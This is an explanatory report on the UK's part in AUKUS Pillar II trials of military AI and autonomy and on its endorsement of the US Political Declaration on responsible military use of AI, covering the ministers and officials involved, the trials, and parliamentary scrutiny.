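# The United Kingdom's role in AUKUS work on military AI and in international declarations on its responsible use

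## What are AUKUS Pillar II and the military AI declarations, and who handles them for the UK?

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, announced in September 2021. Its work has two parts. Under Pillar I, the UK and the US are helping Australia acquire its first nuclear-powered submarines, which will carry conventional weapons. Pillar II covers other advanced military technology, including artificial intelligence (AI).

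Since 2023 the UK has also endorsed international declarations on how armed forces should use AI. A government that endorses one expresses political support but takes on no legal duty.

AI here means any technology that lets a machine do tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence, especially where the machine learns from data how to do them. This is the definition in the Ministry of Defence (MOD) paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The MOD applies its AI policy to office software as well as to battlefield systems.

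### How the partners run Pillar II

In February 2024 the House of Lords Library listed eight areas of work under Pillar II: undersea capabilities, quantum technologies, AI and autonomy, advanced cyber, hypersonic and counter-hypersonic capabilities, electronic warfare, innovation, and information sharing. Officials sometimes speak of six areas instead. *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)* (Nicastro, 2024), a briefing for the US Congress, accounts for the difference by separating six technological areas from two functional ones.

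A working group with members from all three countries leads each area. The House of Commons Library's *AUKUS Pillar 2 Advanced Capabilities Programmes* (2023) reported 17 AUKUS working groups, eight of them for advanced capabilities. A joint steering group oversees the working groups, and a group of senior officials gives overall direction. The three defence ministers, who rank above these officials, meet periodically and announce new joint activities, as they did in California in December 2023.

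Two years later, Air Marshal Tim Jones, the Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff (Force Development), described a slightly different arrangement in the December session of the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He sits on an "advanced capabilities executive group", with project work streams and their working groups beneath it. Two other bodies supply ideas: the International Joint Requirements Oversight Council, where the partners agree which military problems the technology should solve, and a joint capability concepts board, which Jones chairs with his Australian and American counterparts. Maria Eagle, answering for the MOD in Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2025), pointed to the council when asked how the department was carrying out Pillar II.

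Jones told the House of Commons Defence Committee that every partner saw room for firmer deliverables and properly measured targets. He had been in the job for about two months and had not yet sat on the executive group. Contact was more regular at lower levels. The Royal Navy's lead on underwater projects met his counterparts in person three or four times a year and held a video conference with them every six to eight weeks. Jones thought these regular meetings partly explained the good progress in that area.

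The AI and autonomy group aims to speed up the development of AI and autonomous systems and to make each country's systems work with those of the other two, according to an MOD answer of June 2026 in UK Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026). Its main activity is Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT), a series of trials of AI on uncrewed vehicles, for which the partners signed a formal project arrangement in 2024.

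### How a declaration differs

The three AUKUS governments pool data, software and vehicles to produce technology that engineers can test. Its reach is narrow because only the partners take part in the trials and decide what to do with the results.

A political declaration sets norms, or shared expectations about conduct. Any state may endorse it, including one with no military AI, and no state can enforce it against another. The main example is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. Governments have also negotiated texts at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026.

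The two activities therefore need different evidence. An AUKUS trial can succeed or fail on the day, but an endorsement matters only if it leads a government to do something it would not otherwise have done, which is much harder for an outsider to see.

### The ministers

The Defence Secretary is the UK's senior minister for both activities, and the post has changed hands often. The Ministry of Defence's *Secretary of State for Defence* lists Ben Wallace as serving until 2023, Grant Shapps until 2024 and John Healey until June 2026. Healey then left the government, and Dan Jarvis replaced him on 11 June, as the official notice *Ministerial appointment* (2026) records. Jarvis held the post for less than six weeks, until Andy Burnham formed his government in July. The government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Wes Streeting as the new Defence Secretary, Healey as Chancellor of the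 Exchequer and Jarvis as Security Minister.

Below the Defence Secretary, the minister for procurement and industry has usually dealt with AI. James Cartlidge was Minister for Defence Procurement in September 2023, when he gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons. Luke Pollard became Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry in September 2025, and Burnham kept him at the Ministry of Defence (MOD). The MOD's *Minister of State (Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry)* lists both AI capability and AUKUS among his responsibilities.

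That does not quite match what Pollard told the House of Commons Defence Committee in December 2025, when he said that the Labour government had raised the lead ministerial role on AUKUS from the equivalent of his own post to the Defence Secretary. Most likely, the Defence Secretary sets direction and Pollard manages delivery, although the Ministry of Defence does not mention AUKUS by name among the Defence Secretary's current duties. Pollard has provided continuity, having been a defence minister since July 2024 and served under three Defence Secretaries.

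The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office handles the UK's wider diplomacy, of which the declarations are a small part. Ed Miliband has been Foreign Secretary since July 2026, and Stephen Doughty stayed on as a minister of state. The Foreign Office is also involved in AUKUS. Lord Cameron, as Foreign Secretary, reported on AUKUS's progress to the House of Lords in February 2024, and Pollard has said that AUKUS needs the Foreign Office and the Cabinet Office as well as the MOD.

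To coordinate these departments, the Prime Minister appointed a Special Representative on AUKUS, Sir Stephen Lovegrove, who reviewed the UK's part in the partnership and gave evidence to the House of Commons Defence Committee in November (*Oral evidence*, 2025). He had no executive powers, and his appointment was due to end in early 2026. Pollard praised the appointment's effect on co-ordination but said any extension was for the Prime Minister to decide. In April 2026 the committee still called for a more joined-up approach to Pillar II within Whitehall.

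### The officials, officers and scientists

Jones is the most senior military officer with a stated role in running Pillar II for the UK. He took over General Rob Magowan's responsibilities in autumn 2025 and was still in post in March 2026, when he appeared as a witness in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

On the civilian side, the 2022 policy gave the central role to the MOD's Second Permanent Secretary, the deputy to its top civil servant. This official oversees AI across the armed forces jointly with the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff, and has sole charge of AI policy and its ethical framework. Laurence Lee held the post when the policy came out. His successor, Paul Lincoln, told peers in the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) that he answered to ministers for putting the Defence AI Strategy into practice.

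Three specialist bodies do most of the detailed work:

- The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU) writes policy on AI strategy and ethics. Dr Chris Moore-Bick headed it in September 2023, when it was also contributing to a new NATO board on data and AI.
- The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) develops AI and spreads its use across the forces. Commodore Rachel Singleton, its head in September 2023, also served as UK lead for the AUKUS working group on AI and autonomy.
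- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's research agency, gives scientific advice and supplies technology. In December 2023 Dstl reported that American patrol aircraft had used UK algorithms to process data for the first time.

Singleton, the UK's lead in the working group, had jobs in both the DAIC and the DAU. The DAIC exists to get British forces using AI, so that job gave Singleton a direct interest in usable results. The DAU's concerns are closer to those of the declarations.

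### The policy that officials carried abroad

In June 2022 the MOD published two documents together. The Defence AI Strategy set out why the armed forces should adopt AI and who would be responsible for it, and *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* set out how they should do so acceptably. The order of the adjectives in that title reflects MOD officials' wish for rules that would enable adoption. They compared AI to electricity, because planners of a major system begin with what it should achieve and deal with the safety of the wiring during design. The officials did not want to rule out ideas at the earliest stage of planning.

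The statement contains five ethical principles. The Ministry of Defence drew them up with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, after consulting more than 100 experts over 18 months.

1. Human-centricity: those developing a system must assess its good and bad effects on people throughout its life. They must treat everyone it affects with respect, including the targets of military action.
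2. Responsibility: the MOD must establish which humans are responsible for a system and its outcomes, and define how they exercise control.
3. Understanding: the people who work with a system must have an appropriate understanding of it and its outputs, and designers must build in the means for this.
4. Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must act in advance to reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended biases and harms, including any that emerge as a system learns or moves to a new setting.
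5. Reliability: systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

These principles are broad, but some of the detail beneath them is more informative. On understanding, the MOD accepted that nobody can fully explain some machine-learning systems. It asked instead that staff be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy the people formally accountable. It was stricter on responsibility, saying that the officer or official who carries the risk should refuse a system without clear lines of accountability.

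Even with the principles in place, every new weapon needs a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether international law would prohibit its use. The MOD also intended the principles to be the core of its effort to create agreed international norms.

### Context-appropriate human involvement

For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the UK's standard is "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2022 the Ministry of Defence said that this could mean supervising a system in real time or setting the limits within which it operates, so a person need not approve each shot. Its example was a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than any human could react.

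The Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) explains most fully how context affects the appropriate level of autonomy. Context includes a system's purpose, its surroundings, the likely threats and the risk that it will misbehave. A high-speed air defence system might therefore warrant more autonomy than a system used in a complex urban environment. A likely reason is that an incoming missile is easy to distinguish from other objects and leaves only seconds to respond, while a machine in a city street full of civilians might mistake them for fighters.

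"Human involvement" covers every point at which authorised and qualified people use their judgement to direct or limit the system. This happens before use, in testing and training; during use, when commanders choose targets, set parameters and monitor performance; and after use, when staff investigate what went wrong and update the software.

The Lords committee found it difficult to say how much involvement the standard requires at minimum. It asked the government to define a "fully" autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from its operator. The Ministry of Defence refused, objecting that such a definition is based on what a system could do at one stage of its life and leaves out controls applied at other stages. It also feared that campaigners would treat any official definition as the starting point for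 a treaty banning certain weapons, which it called a threat to UK defence interests.

The first objection has some merit, because an automatic defence system could fall under a definition of this kind even if its crew had restricted it to a patch of empty sea. But the refusal makes it hard for Parliament to test the UK's assurance that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, since there is no definition or minimum level of control to test it against.

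The same reasoning helps explain the UK's interest in declarations. In 2022 the MOD said the best approach to autonomy in weapons was to build "norms of use and positive obligations", and that its primary forum for discussing the issue was a group of experts at the United Nations. A non-binding text lets the UK promote such norms without accepting a prohibition.

### The AI Ethics Advisory Panel

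The MOD takes outside advice on its principles from an AI Ethics Advisory Panel. The Second Permanent Secretary chairs the panel, a role held by Lee in 2022 and by Lincoln by September 2023. Its original members included Nick Colosimo of the arms company BAE Systems, the Oxford philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, and Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, an organisation that shares its name with the legal review. The panel cannot make decisions, and as of June 2022 it had taken no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety. Its members' help with the five principles therefore does not imply that they approve of the UK's position on weapons.

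At its sixth meeting, in September 2023, the panel agreed that the MOD would publish minutes of future meetings. The minutes of that session, the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2023), show officials trying to apply the principles. Staff had held workshops with three project teams, working on surveillance and reconnaissance, on command and control, and on predicting the redeployment of personnel. Existing MOD procedures covered some of the principles well, while others needed specific attention. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation recommended clearer guidance on when in a project's life a team should consider ethics. Panel members thought workshops could help guard against "ethics washing", which a checklist alone might not do.

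The minutes name the senior attendees but list legal and policy advisers only by job, and they summarise the panel's discussion without attributing views to individual members. They show what the panel discussed, but much less about who disagreed with the MOD or whether a project changed as a result.

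## What did the AUKUS AI trials do, and what did the UK contribute?

The UK hosted the first AUKUS trial of AI in April 2023, ten months after the MOD published its ethical principles. By August 2024 the partners had also reported a test of robotic ground vehicles in Australia, the use of British algorithms on American patrol aircraft, and a larger drone trial in the United States. The three governments have published a good deal about who took part and what equipment they brought, but very little about how well the equipment worked.

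### Upavon, April 2023

Dstl organised the first trial at Upavon, an airfield in Wiltshire. More than 70 military staff, civilian officials and contractors took part. They flew drones from different countries together as a swarm to detect and track military vehicles in real time.

The aircraft included the British Blue Bear Ghost and Australia's CT220, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023). The ground vehicles were a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior armoured vehicle, a Viking uncrewed vehicle, a hired Abbot self-propelled gun and an OT-90, an armoured vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc. This mix probably gave the software both friendly and hostile types to tell apart. The ministry named no American aircraft, so the US contribution may have been mainly software and expertise.

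Lieutenant General Rob Magowan, then Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff for military capability, attended for the UK with senior American and Australian officials. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) reported that its delegation visited on 28 April. The British participants were Dstl, the DAIC and two companies, Blue Bear and Frazer-Nash Consultancy.

Both governments claimed "world firsts" for retraining AI models while the drones were in flight and for exchanging models between countries. A model here is software that has learned from labelled pictures to recognise certain objects. A large set of numbers, called weights, holds what it has learned. In general terms, live retraining works like this:

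1. Before the flight, engineers train a model on pictures of the vehicles they expect to find, and load it onto the drone.
2. In flight, the model searches the camera images and marks possible targets, usually with a score for how confident each match is.
3. The drone meets a type of vehicle that the model does not know, or the commander wants it to look for something else.
4. People label pictures of the new target, and a computer trains the model further on them, which changes the weights.
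5. The team tests the new version on other pictures. It should recognise the new target without having become worse at recognising the old ones.
6. A radio link carries the new weights to the drone, which switches to the new version without landing.

The Australian government said the retraining took place "at the edge", which means close to the operation instead of in a distant data centre. Neither government said whether the computer was on the aircraft or on the ground nearby, or how long the retraining took.

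One country shares a model by giving its weights to another, whose drones then run it. This saves the second country from collecting the same pictures and repeating the training. The two countries need compatible software and the same labels for the same vehicles. They also need to check the model again, because a model trained on pictures from a British camera may perform worse with an Australian camera.

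Retraining also creates a safety problem. Each round in effect produces a new model, so the tests done before take-off no longer fully apply. The fifth step guards against this, but a commander in a hurry has a reason to shorten it. The MOD said the teams had applied "test and evaluation processes" to their joint models but did not describe those processes. Its principles call for demonstrable reliability, and the Political Declaration also covers testing.

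### TORVICE, late 2023

The second trial, Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments (TORVICE), added an opponent and took place in South Australia in late 2023. An MOD answer on Parallel Parliament mentions a demonstration there in October, which was almost certainly this trial.

The UK and the US supplied robotic ground vehicles, and Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with satellite navigation such as GPS. The attacks tested whether the vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected to their network. Such attacks can blind a vehicle's sensors, give it a false position or cut its link to the operator. Losing the link especially weakens human control, because the operator must then rely on limits set beforehand.

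Guy Powell of Dstl, the trial's technical authority, said the scientists needed to know how robust the systems were under attack. Lieutenant Colonel Russ Atherton, Dstl's military adviser, stressed that commanders would gain from placing sensors and supplies across a larger area.

The two published accounts describe the missions differently. The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* gives route reconnaissance as its example. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) adds that some vehicles stood in for autonomous launchers, on missions that included long-range precision fires (artillery or missile strikes). None of the vehicles carried weapons. The two accounts are compatible, but the British one does not indicate that the partners were preparing for armed systems.

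The Australians called the trial a success, and the UK said the vehicles had carried out a large number of missions. Neither said how many missions failed or which attacks worked best. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of weaknesses would help an enemy. But without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the vehicles coped well or the scientists learned a lot from watching them fail.

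### British algorithms on patrol aircraft

The patrol aircraft work came closer to everyday military use because it put AI on aircraft that crews already flew. In December 2023, Dstl reported that American maritime patrol aircraft had used British algorithms. It said the software would allow quick analysis of large amounts of data and so improve the partners' ability to hunt submarines. Tom Scales, the UK national lead for the work, credited colleagues in government and industry in all three countries.

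During Exercise Talisman Sabre in 2025, AI aboard a P-8A Poseidon patrol aircraft analysed data for the crew in flight. The Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) credits the system to all three AUKUS partners but does not specify the UK's contribution.

### Project Convergence, reported in August 2024

In another part of the RAAIT series, the partners used drones again at Project Convergence, a multinational exercise run by the United States. Several drones from each country flew in the same airspace, while a joint team retrained AI models and loaded them onto the aircraft. Commodore Rachel Singleton, who led for the UK on the AUKUS working group, said that troops from one country would in future use capabilities developed across all three.

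Around 500 British soldiers took part in Project Convergence, which included the AUKUS trial. Deloitte, Cambridge Consultants, IQHQ, Blue Bear and Frazer-Nash helped Dstl. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon's director for trusted AI, told the Australian Department of Defence (2024) that the Americans benefited because the partners no longer trained their systems only on US operational data.

The British announcement sounds more dramatic than the Australian one. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* says the drones "allow a human operator to locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground". The Australian announcement says the team worked on models to detect targets for "simulated strike".

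The two accounts most likely differ because the UK was describing what the technology is for, while Australia was describing what happened in the trial. The drones found targets and passed on the information, and the strikes were simulated. Neither government reported that an AUKUS drone had fired a weapon or destroyed anything. The UK also said that the partners were keeping "context-appropriate meaningful human control", which differs slightly from the wording of its usual standard, but it did not explain what the operator had to approve.

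### What a "world first" can show

The trial at Upavon showed that engineers from the three AUKUS countries could run their models on one another's aircraft and change the models during a flight. The partners had not done this together before, and it required technical skill and a willingness to share sensitive software.

The governments did not publish enough to show how well the drones at Upavon or Project Convergence detected targets. A detector can miss a tank or mistake a tractor for one, and engineers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. An outsider would therefore need both error rates, the conditions in which the teams measured them, and a comparison with trained people doing the same job, none of which the governments published. The UK said that AI had helped to cut the time needed to identify targets, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous,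 AI-enabled Sensing Systems* described the goal as a shorter gap between sensing a target and responding, but neither gave a figure.

People outside government can't easily check that an event was a world first, because other armed forces also keep their experiments secret. Breaking Defense's *The AI side of AUKUS* attributed the claim of "firsts" at Upavon to the MOD rather than stating it as fact.

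The UK government's claims that these trials were firsts also overlap. In 2023 the MOD announced the first joint deployment of the three countries' AI-enabled equipment, which worked in real time. In 2024 the government called Project Convergence the first use of autonomy and AI sensing in a "real-time military environment". In June 2026 the MOD told Parliament that the partners had tested the "first-ever integration of AI-enabled autonomous systems" at Talisman Sabre in 2025. Each event may have been new in some respect, but the wording does not make clear what had changed from one to the next.

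Luke Pollard gave the MOD's reason for publishing so little when he was asked in February 2026 about an AI project for cyber defence. He replied that the department does not routinely comment on the development, deployment or performance of its AI projects because doing so could harm national security (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Warfare*, 2026). This is a fair reason to withhold the error rates of a system that British forces may use in war, but a weaker one for not saying whether a trial met its targets.

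### Did RAAIT enter national programmes in 2024?

In December 2023 the three defence ministers said they intended to integrate RAAIT into national programmes during 2024. The public record does not show that they did so. In August 2024 the UK was still saying the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven".

The partners did complete the RAAIT project arrangement that year. Pollard told the UK Parliament in June 2026 that, besides the working group's general aims, the arrangement covers evaluating and improving the dependability of autonomous systems. Such an agreement makes later integration easier but does not itself supply any equipment.

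By then the main new product was an "AI Toolbox", which will let the partners quickly train, retrain and share models. It should turn the live retraining that engineers did at Upavon into a routine process. The MOD said that the partners had developed and tested "early iterations" at the British Army's Warfighting Experiment. Three years after Upavon, the shared tool was still at an early stage, and the MOD did not name a British programme that had adopted it.

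Some integration may have happened in secret. The patrol aircraft algorithms may also count as integration, but the MOD told Parliament only that the partners had developed them "for use on" their P-8s, not whether British crews use them routinely.

The Warfighting Experiment took place on Salisbury Plain in March 2026, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*. The partners flew drones and exchanged sensor data through a shared command hub in near real time. The department's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes what seems to be the same event, a three-week experiment in almost constant rain. It ended with assessed missions that tested the operators and the limits of the technology. Lance Corporal Smith, who took part, thought the team had made great progress but the systems needed more work.

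### From AI trials to underwater weapons

The most visible Pillar II work has since been underwater. At Talisman Sabre in 2025, operators in Australia remotely controlled Excalibur, a large experimental Royal Navy submarine, while it was in European waters. They also controlled an Australian equivalent. Air Marshal Tim Jones cited this to the House of Commons Defence Committee as evidence of progress. Fred Thomas, a Labour MP on the committee, objected that different companies had built the two vessels, so the countries had not developed them together. Jones replied that the most advanced collaboration is often on the technology inside a vehicle, and that the partners do not need to buy identical vehicles.

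Both had a point. Shared control software is useful even if the vessels differ, and it may be harder to build than a common hull. But Jones had just told the committee that Pillar II was about "co-creation", and by that measure the demonstration achieved less than joint development would have.

In May 2026 John Healey and his American and Australian counterparts met in Singapore and announced the first Pillar II "signature project", to develop payloads, such as sensors and weapons, for uncrewed underwater vessels. The UK government promised the first capabilities by 2027 in *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership*. The ministers' passage on Pillar II, in the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore*, does not mention AI. The payloads may well use it, but the ministers chose a naval project rather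 than RAAIT as their first priority.

Excalibur, a 12-metre vessel built in Plymouth, then fired a torpedo in UK waters in September 2026. The US and Australia had jointly developed the torpedo, a heavyweight weapon for sinking ships and submarines. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) called it the first time that the UK or the US had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel. The firing used a real weapon, unlike the simulated strikes at Project Convergence. However, the Prime Minister's Office presented it as an advance in submarine technology and did not credit AI with choosing or attacking a target. The firing is good evidence that the UK can put an allied weapon on an uncrewed vessel, but weak evidence about British military AI.

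Andy Burnham announced the firing alongside the start of work on a new UK-US partnership on AI and autonomy. The MOD's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce will work with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had also taken part in Project Convergence. They aim to speed up delivery of AI that both countries' forces can trust and use together, partly to protect sea lanes and airspace.

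Australia is not a member of the partnership. The Prime Minister's Office said that the partnership would build on AUKUS technology, but gave no reason for leaving Australia out. Two countries may agree on projects faster than three. But the UK now has a second channel for much of the work that the AUKUS group on AI and autonomy was set up to do, and the governments have not explained how they will divide that work between the two.

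In October, all three partners met again off southern California to test crewed and autonomous vessels (Singsit, 2026, *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*). Australia used that month's Maritime Big Play exercise in San Diego to show payloads for its own uncrewed vessels (Australian Defence Ministers, 2026, *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities*).

### Has Pillar II delivered?

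In an earlier Commons report on defence AI, MPs called Pillar II a "generational opportunity" for British companies in the field. The contracts so far have been small. Jones said in December 2025 that the AI and autonomy programmes had awarded ten, worth £13 million in total, with eight British companies among the suppliers. In the same session, Pollard said the government had committed £4 billion to autonomy.

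Jones acknowledged the gap between trials and equipment, telling the committee, "We are not scaling these things yet." He said he wanted capability in the hands of the people who fight, not "endless science projects". Ian Roome, a Liberal Democrat MP, said companies were spending money without knowing what the partners wanted them to build. Pollard accepted that the partners should concentrate on a few signature projects, as Sir Stephen Lovegrove had recommended.

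The committee was harsher in April 2026, when it found that progress had been "inadequate" and that Pillar II was "rapidly losing credibility", as quoted in Beyond the Vote's *8th Report* (2026). It wanted the partners to agree on priority programmes quickly and to delay admitting other countries until they had tangible results. Its finding covered Pillar II as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the AI trials went better or worse than the rest.

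The signature project, announced a month later, partly answered this criticism. By October it had funding and a delivery date, but the governments had not said publicly what would come next, as Shephard's *Five years on* pointed out.

In December, Bryce Barros, a fellow of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), made a broader case in ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026). He argues that equipment reaches users after a successful experiment only if the results inform decisions about what to develop further, buy and issue to forces. He would start with a military problem that the partners share, check whether existing equipment or a change of tactics could solve it, and then use experiments to address any remaining gaps. He would judge Pillar II by performance against agreed requirements and by the time from an agreed need to the first equipment in service, not by the number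 of demonstrations.

The governments' best answer is the patrol aircraft software, which a crew used in flight during a major exercise. Pollard also argued that Pillar II technology may end up as a component or code inside something else, where it is less visible than a submarine. That is reasonable, and early research would suffer if every trial had to lead to a purchase. But Barros's two measures would work for code as well as for vehicles, and the governments have published neither for RAAIT. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations look ahead to 2026* (2026) mentions plans for a shared test environment where the partners could simulate real operations. This might at least give them a common way to compare results.

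## What did the UK commit to by endorsing the US Political Declaration?

By endorsing the Political Declaration in 2023, the UK promised to apply ten measures to its military AI, on matters such as legal review, training and testing. Nearly all of them matched existing MOD policy. The newer part was a set of pledges to the other endorsing states, including one to release appropriate information about how the UK was carrying out the measures.

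### From a US text to a shared one

The United States launched the Declaration on 16 February 2023 at the summit in The Hague. Bonnie Jenkins, then US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control, invited all states to join (Reuters, 2023), but none did so publicly at the time. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, later wrote in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) that the first draft had essentially restated US policy, and that its main failing was the United States "largely speaking alone".

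American officials then revised the text. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, give allies and partners part of the credit. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the Declaration. The paper does not name the allies, so it is hard to tell whether any of the wording was British.

The UK had endorsed the Declaration by 1 November 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsers while visiting Britain, where the government was holding its AI Safety Summit. The White House listed the UK among at least 30 countries, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, while Steene and Jenks put the total at 32. No British minister appears to have announced the endorsement, which is a little surprising given the summit. The summit's Bletchley Declaration is a separate text and does not deal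 specifically with military AI.

On 13 November the United States and 45 other states began putting the Declaration into practice, according to the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The group included Britain and Australia but not China, as Wang noted in *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China*.

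The endorsing states first met in full on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. CISSM, a research centre at the university, co-hosted the meeting and counted 161 representatives from 60 countries in *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024). By then 54 states had endorsed the declaration. They planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The UK led none of them. Breaking Defense reported in *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) that the agenda drew heavily on the Pentagon's approach.

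The participants planned to meet again in 2025, but there has been little public sign of the process since. The current US administration does not appear to have withdrawn or reaffirmed the Declaration, though it declined to endorse a separate document, the text of the 2026 summit in A Coruña. The Declaration has no expiry date and no procedure for leaving, so the UK's commitment still stands. The follow-up, which depended on the State Department to organise it, has probably weakened.

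### The ten measures

The measures in the final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* apply to all military AI, which Steene and Jenks take to include payroll software as well as weapons. In plain words, endorsing states should:

1. see that their armed forces adopt and apply principles for responsible AI;
2. take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of AI within international law, and consider how AI could help protect civilians;
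3. have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence uses, including weapons;
4. act early to minimise unintended bias;
5. make sure that staff take appropriate care when they develop, deploy or use AI;
6. develop AI with methods, data and documentation that their own defence staff can understand and audit;
7. train the people who use AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and not to trust it unthinkingly;
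8. give each system explicit, well-defined uses and design it for them;
9. test safety, security and effectiveness rigorously throughout a system's life, and check that systems which keep learning have not lost critical safety features;
10. put safeguards against failure in place, such as the means to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

What the UK committed to depends largely on the word "appropriate", which qualifies the care, testing and safeguards. Steene and Jenks read it as a sliding scale, with stricter testing for systems whose failure would do more harm. They also say the measure on auditing covers only a state's own defence staff. A government could satisfy it without showing anything to its parliament.

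### What changed between February and November

The February version had twelve statements, which the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems listed in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. Under one, states should "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. The November text does not mention nuclear weapons. CNAS urged Washington to seek agreement on the missing passage. The most likely explanation for the cut is that more governments would endorse a text without it. The document from the 2024 Seoul summit later included a reference to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, as Dawn reported in *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*.

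Several smaller edits also loosened the text:

- In February, staff were to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over AI, including in weapons. In November they needed only to take appropriate care.
- The February text asked states to design systems that people could disengage or deactivate. By November this was just one example of a possible safeguard.
- States no longer had to publish their principles, only to adopt and implement them.
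- A proposal to discuss how the practices should apply to exports of military AI disappeared.

The drafters also added passages on protecting civilians and on over-trusting machines. The second deals with a common way for human control to fail, in which a person is present but approves whatever the machine suggests.

In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had already described the February commitments as among the weakest any state had proposed in UN discussions. The group wants a treaty, so it was unlikely to welcome any voluntary text. But the version the UK endorsed was looser than the February one on human judgement and deactivation, the issues that matter most for weapons.

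### What endorsement added to UK policy

The MOD's five principles already addressed many of the same issues as the Declaration, including bias, reliability and human responsibility. The UK already went further than the Declaration on legal review. Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, told Parliament in September 2022 that serving military lawyers reviewed new weapons under Article 36 (*Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). Article 36 makes these reviews a treaty obligation, whereas the Declaration mentions legal reviews only as an example of a suitable step.

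The measures on well-defined uses and on switching systems off were more specific than the five principles. The other main additions were the pledges that follow the ten measures, in which the UK promised to release information about its progress, continue discussions with the other endorsers and promote the measures abroad. Other governments can cite these pledges when asking what the UK has done, but cannot use them to compel an answer.

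On the public evidence, the UK endorsed a text that fitted its existing policy and then carried on with that policy. If endorsement had changed how the Ministry of Defence (MOD) works, the department would probably have cited it. But it did not mention the Declaration in its February 2024 reply to the Lords, in the detailed AI rules it published that November, or in its October 2025 report on applying them. The omission from the reply is the strongest evidence, because there the department listed the UK's international work on military AI, including the Hague summit, NATO's AI strategy and a 16-nation AI Partnership for Defense. Officials may still refer to the Declaration in private.

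### The Lords committee and the government's reply

The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee examined UK policy while the government was endorsing the Declaration. In September 2023 it heard evidence from James Cartlidge, Paul Lincoln and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, the deputy commander of Strategic Command. It reported on 1 December, and three of its requests went well beyond the Declaration.

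The first was the definition of autonomous weapons, which the government refused because it feared encouraging a ban. It said that Russia's war in Ukraine made this the worst possible time to take that risk. It expected adversaries to use legal pressure to hold back British research while ignoring the same limits. It also argued that existing law prohibited the irresponsible conduct that worried the committee.

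The second request was for swift agreement on an international instrument prohibiting weapons unable to comply with international humanitarian law. The government replied that this law was already effective and applied to any technology. It preferred to work through the UN group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, where in March 2023 it had co-sponsored draft articles on preventing weapons that by their nature cannot be used lawfully. It had also joined the consensus on a new mandate for the group, to draw up "elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind. So the UK was willing to negotiate a text, but wanted it to explain existing law and saw no need for new prohibitions.

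A weakness of this position is that the law does not specify how much human control a learning system needs, although it forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. The government accepted that its legal reviews would have to adapt to systems whose behaviour changes over time. When the committee asked for thresholds that would trigger a new review, the government said only that one would be appropriate after a "material" change. AUKUS engineers have retrained models while drones were in the air. A team doing that with an armed system would need to know beforehand which changes count as material.

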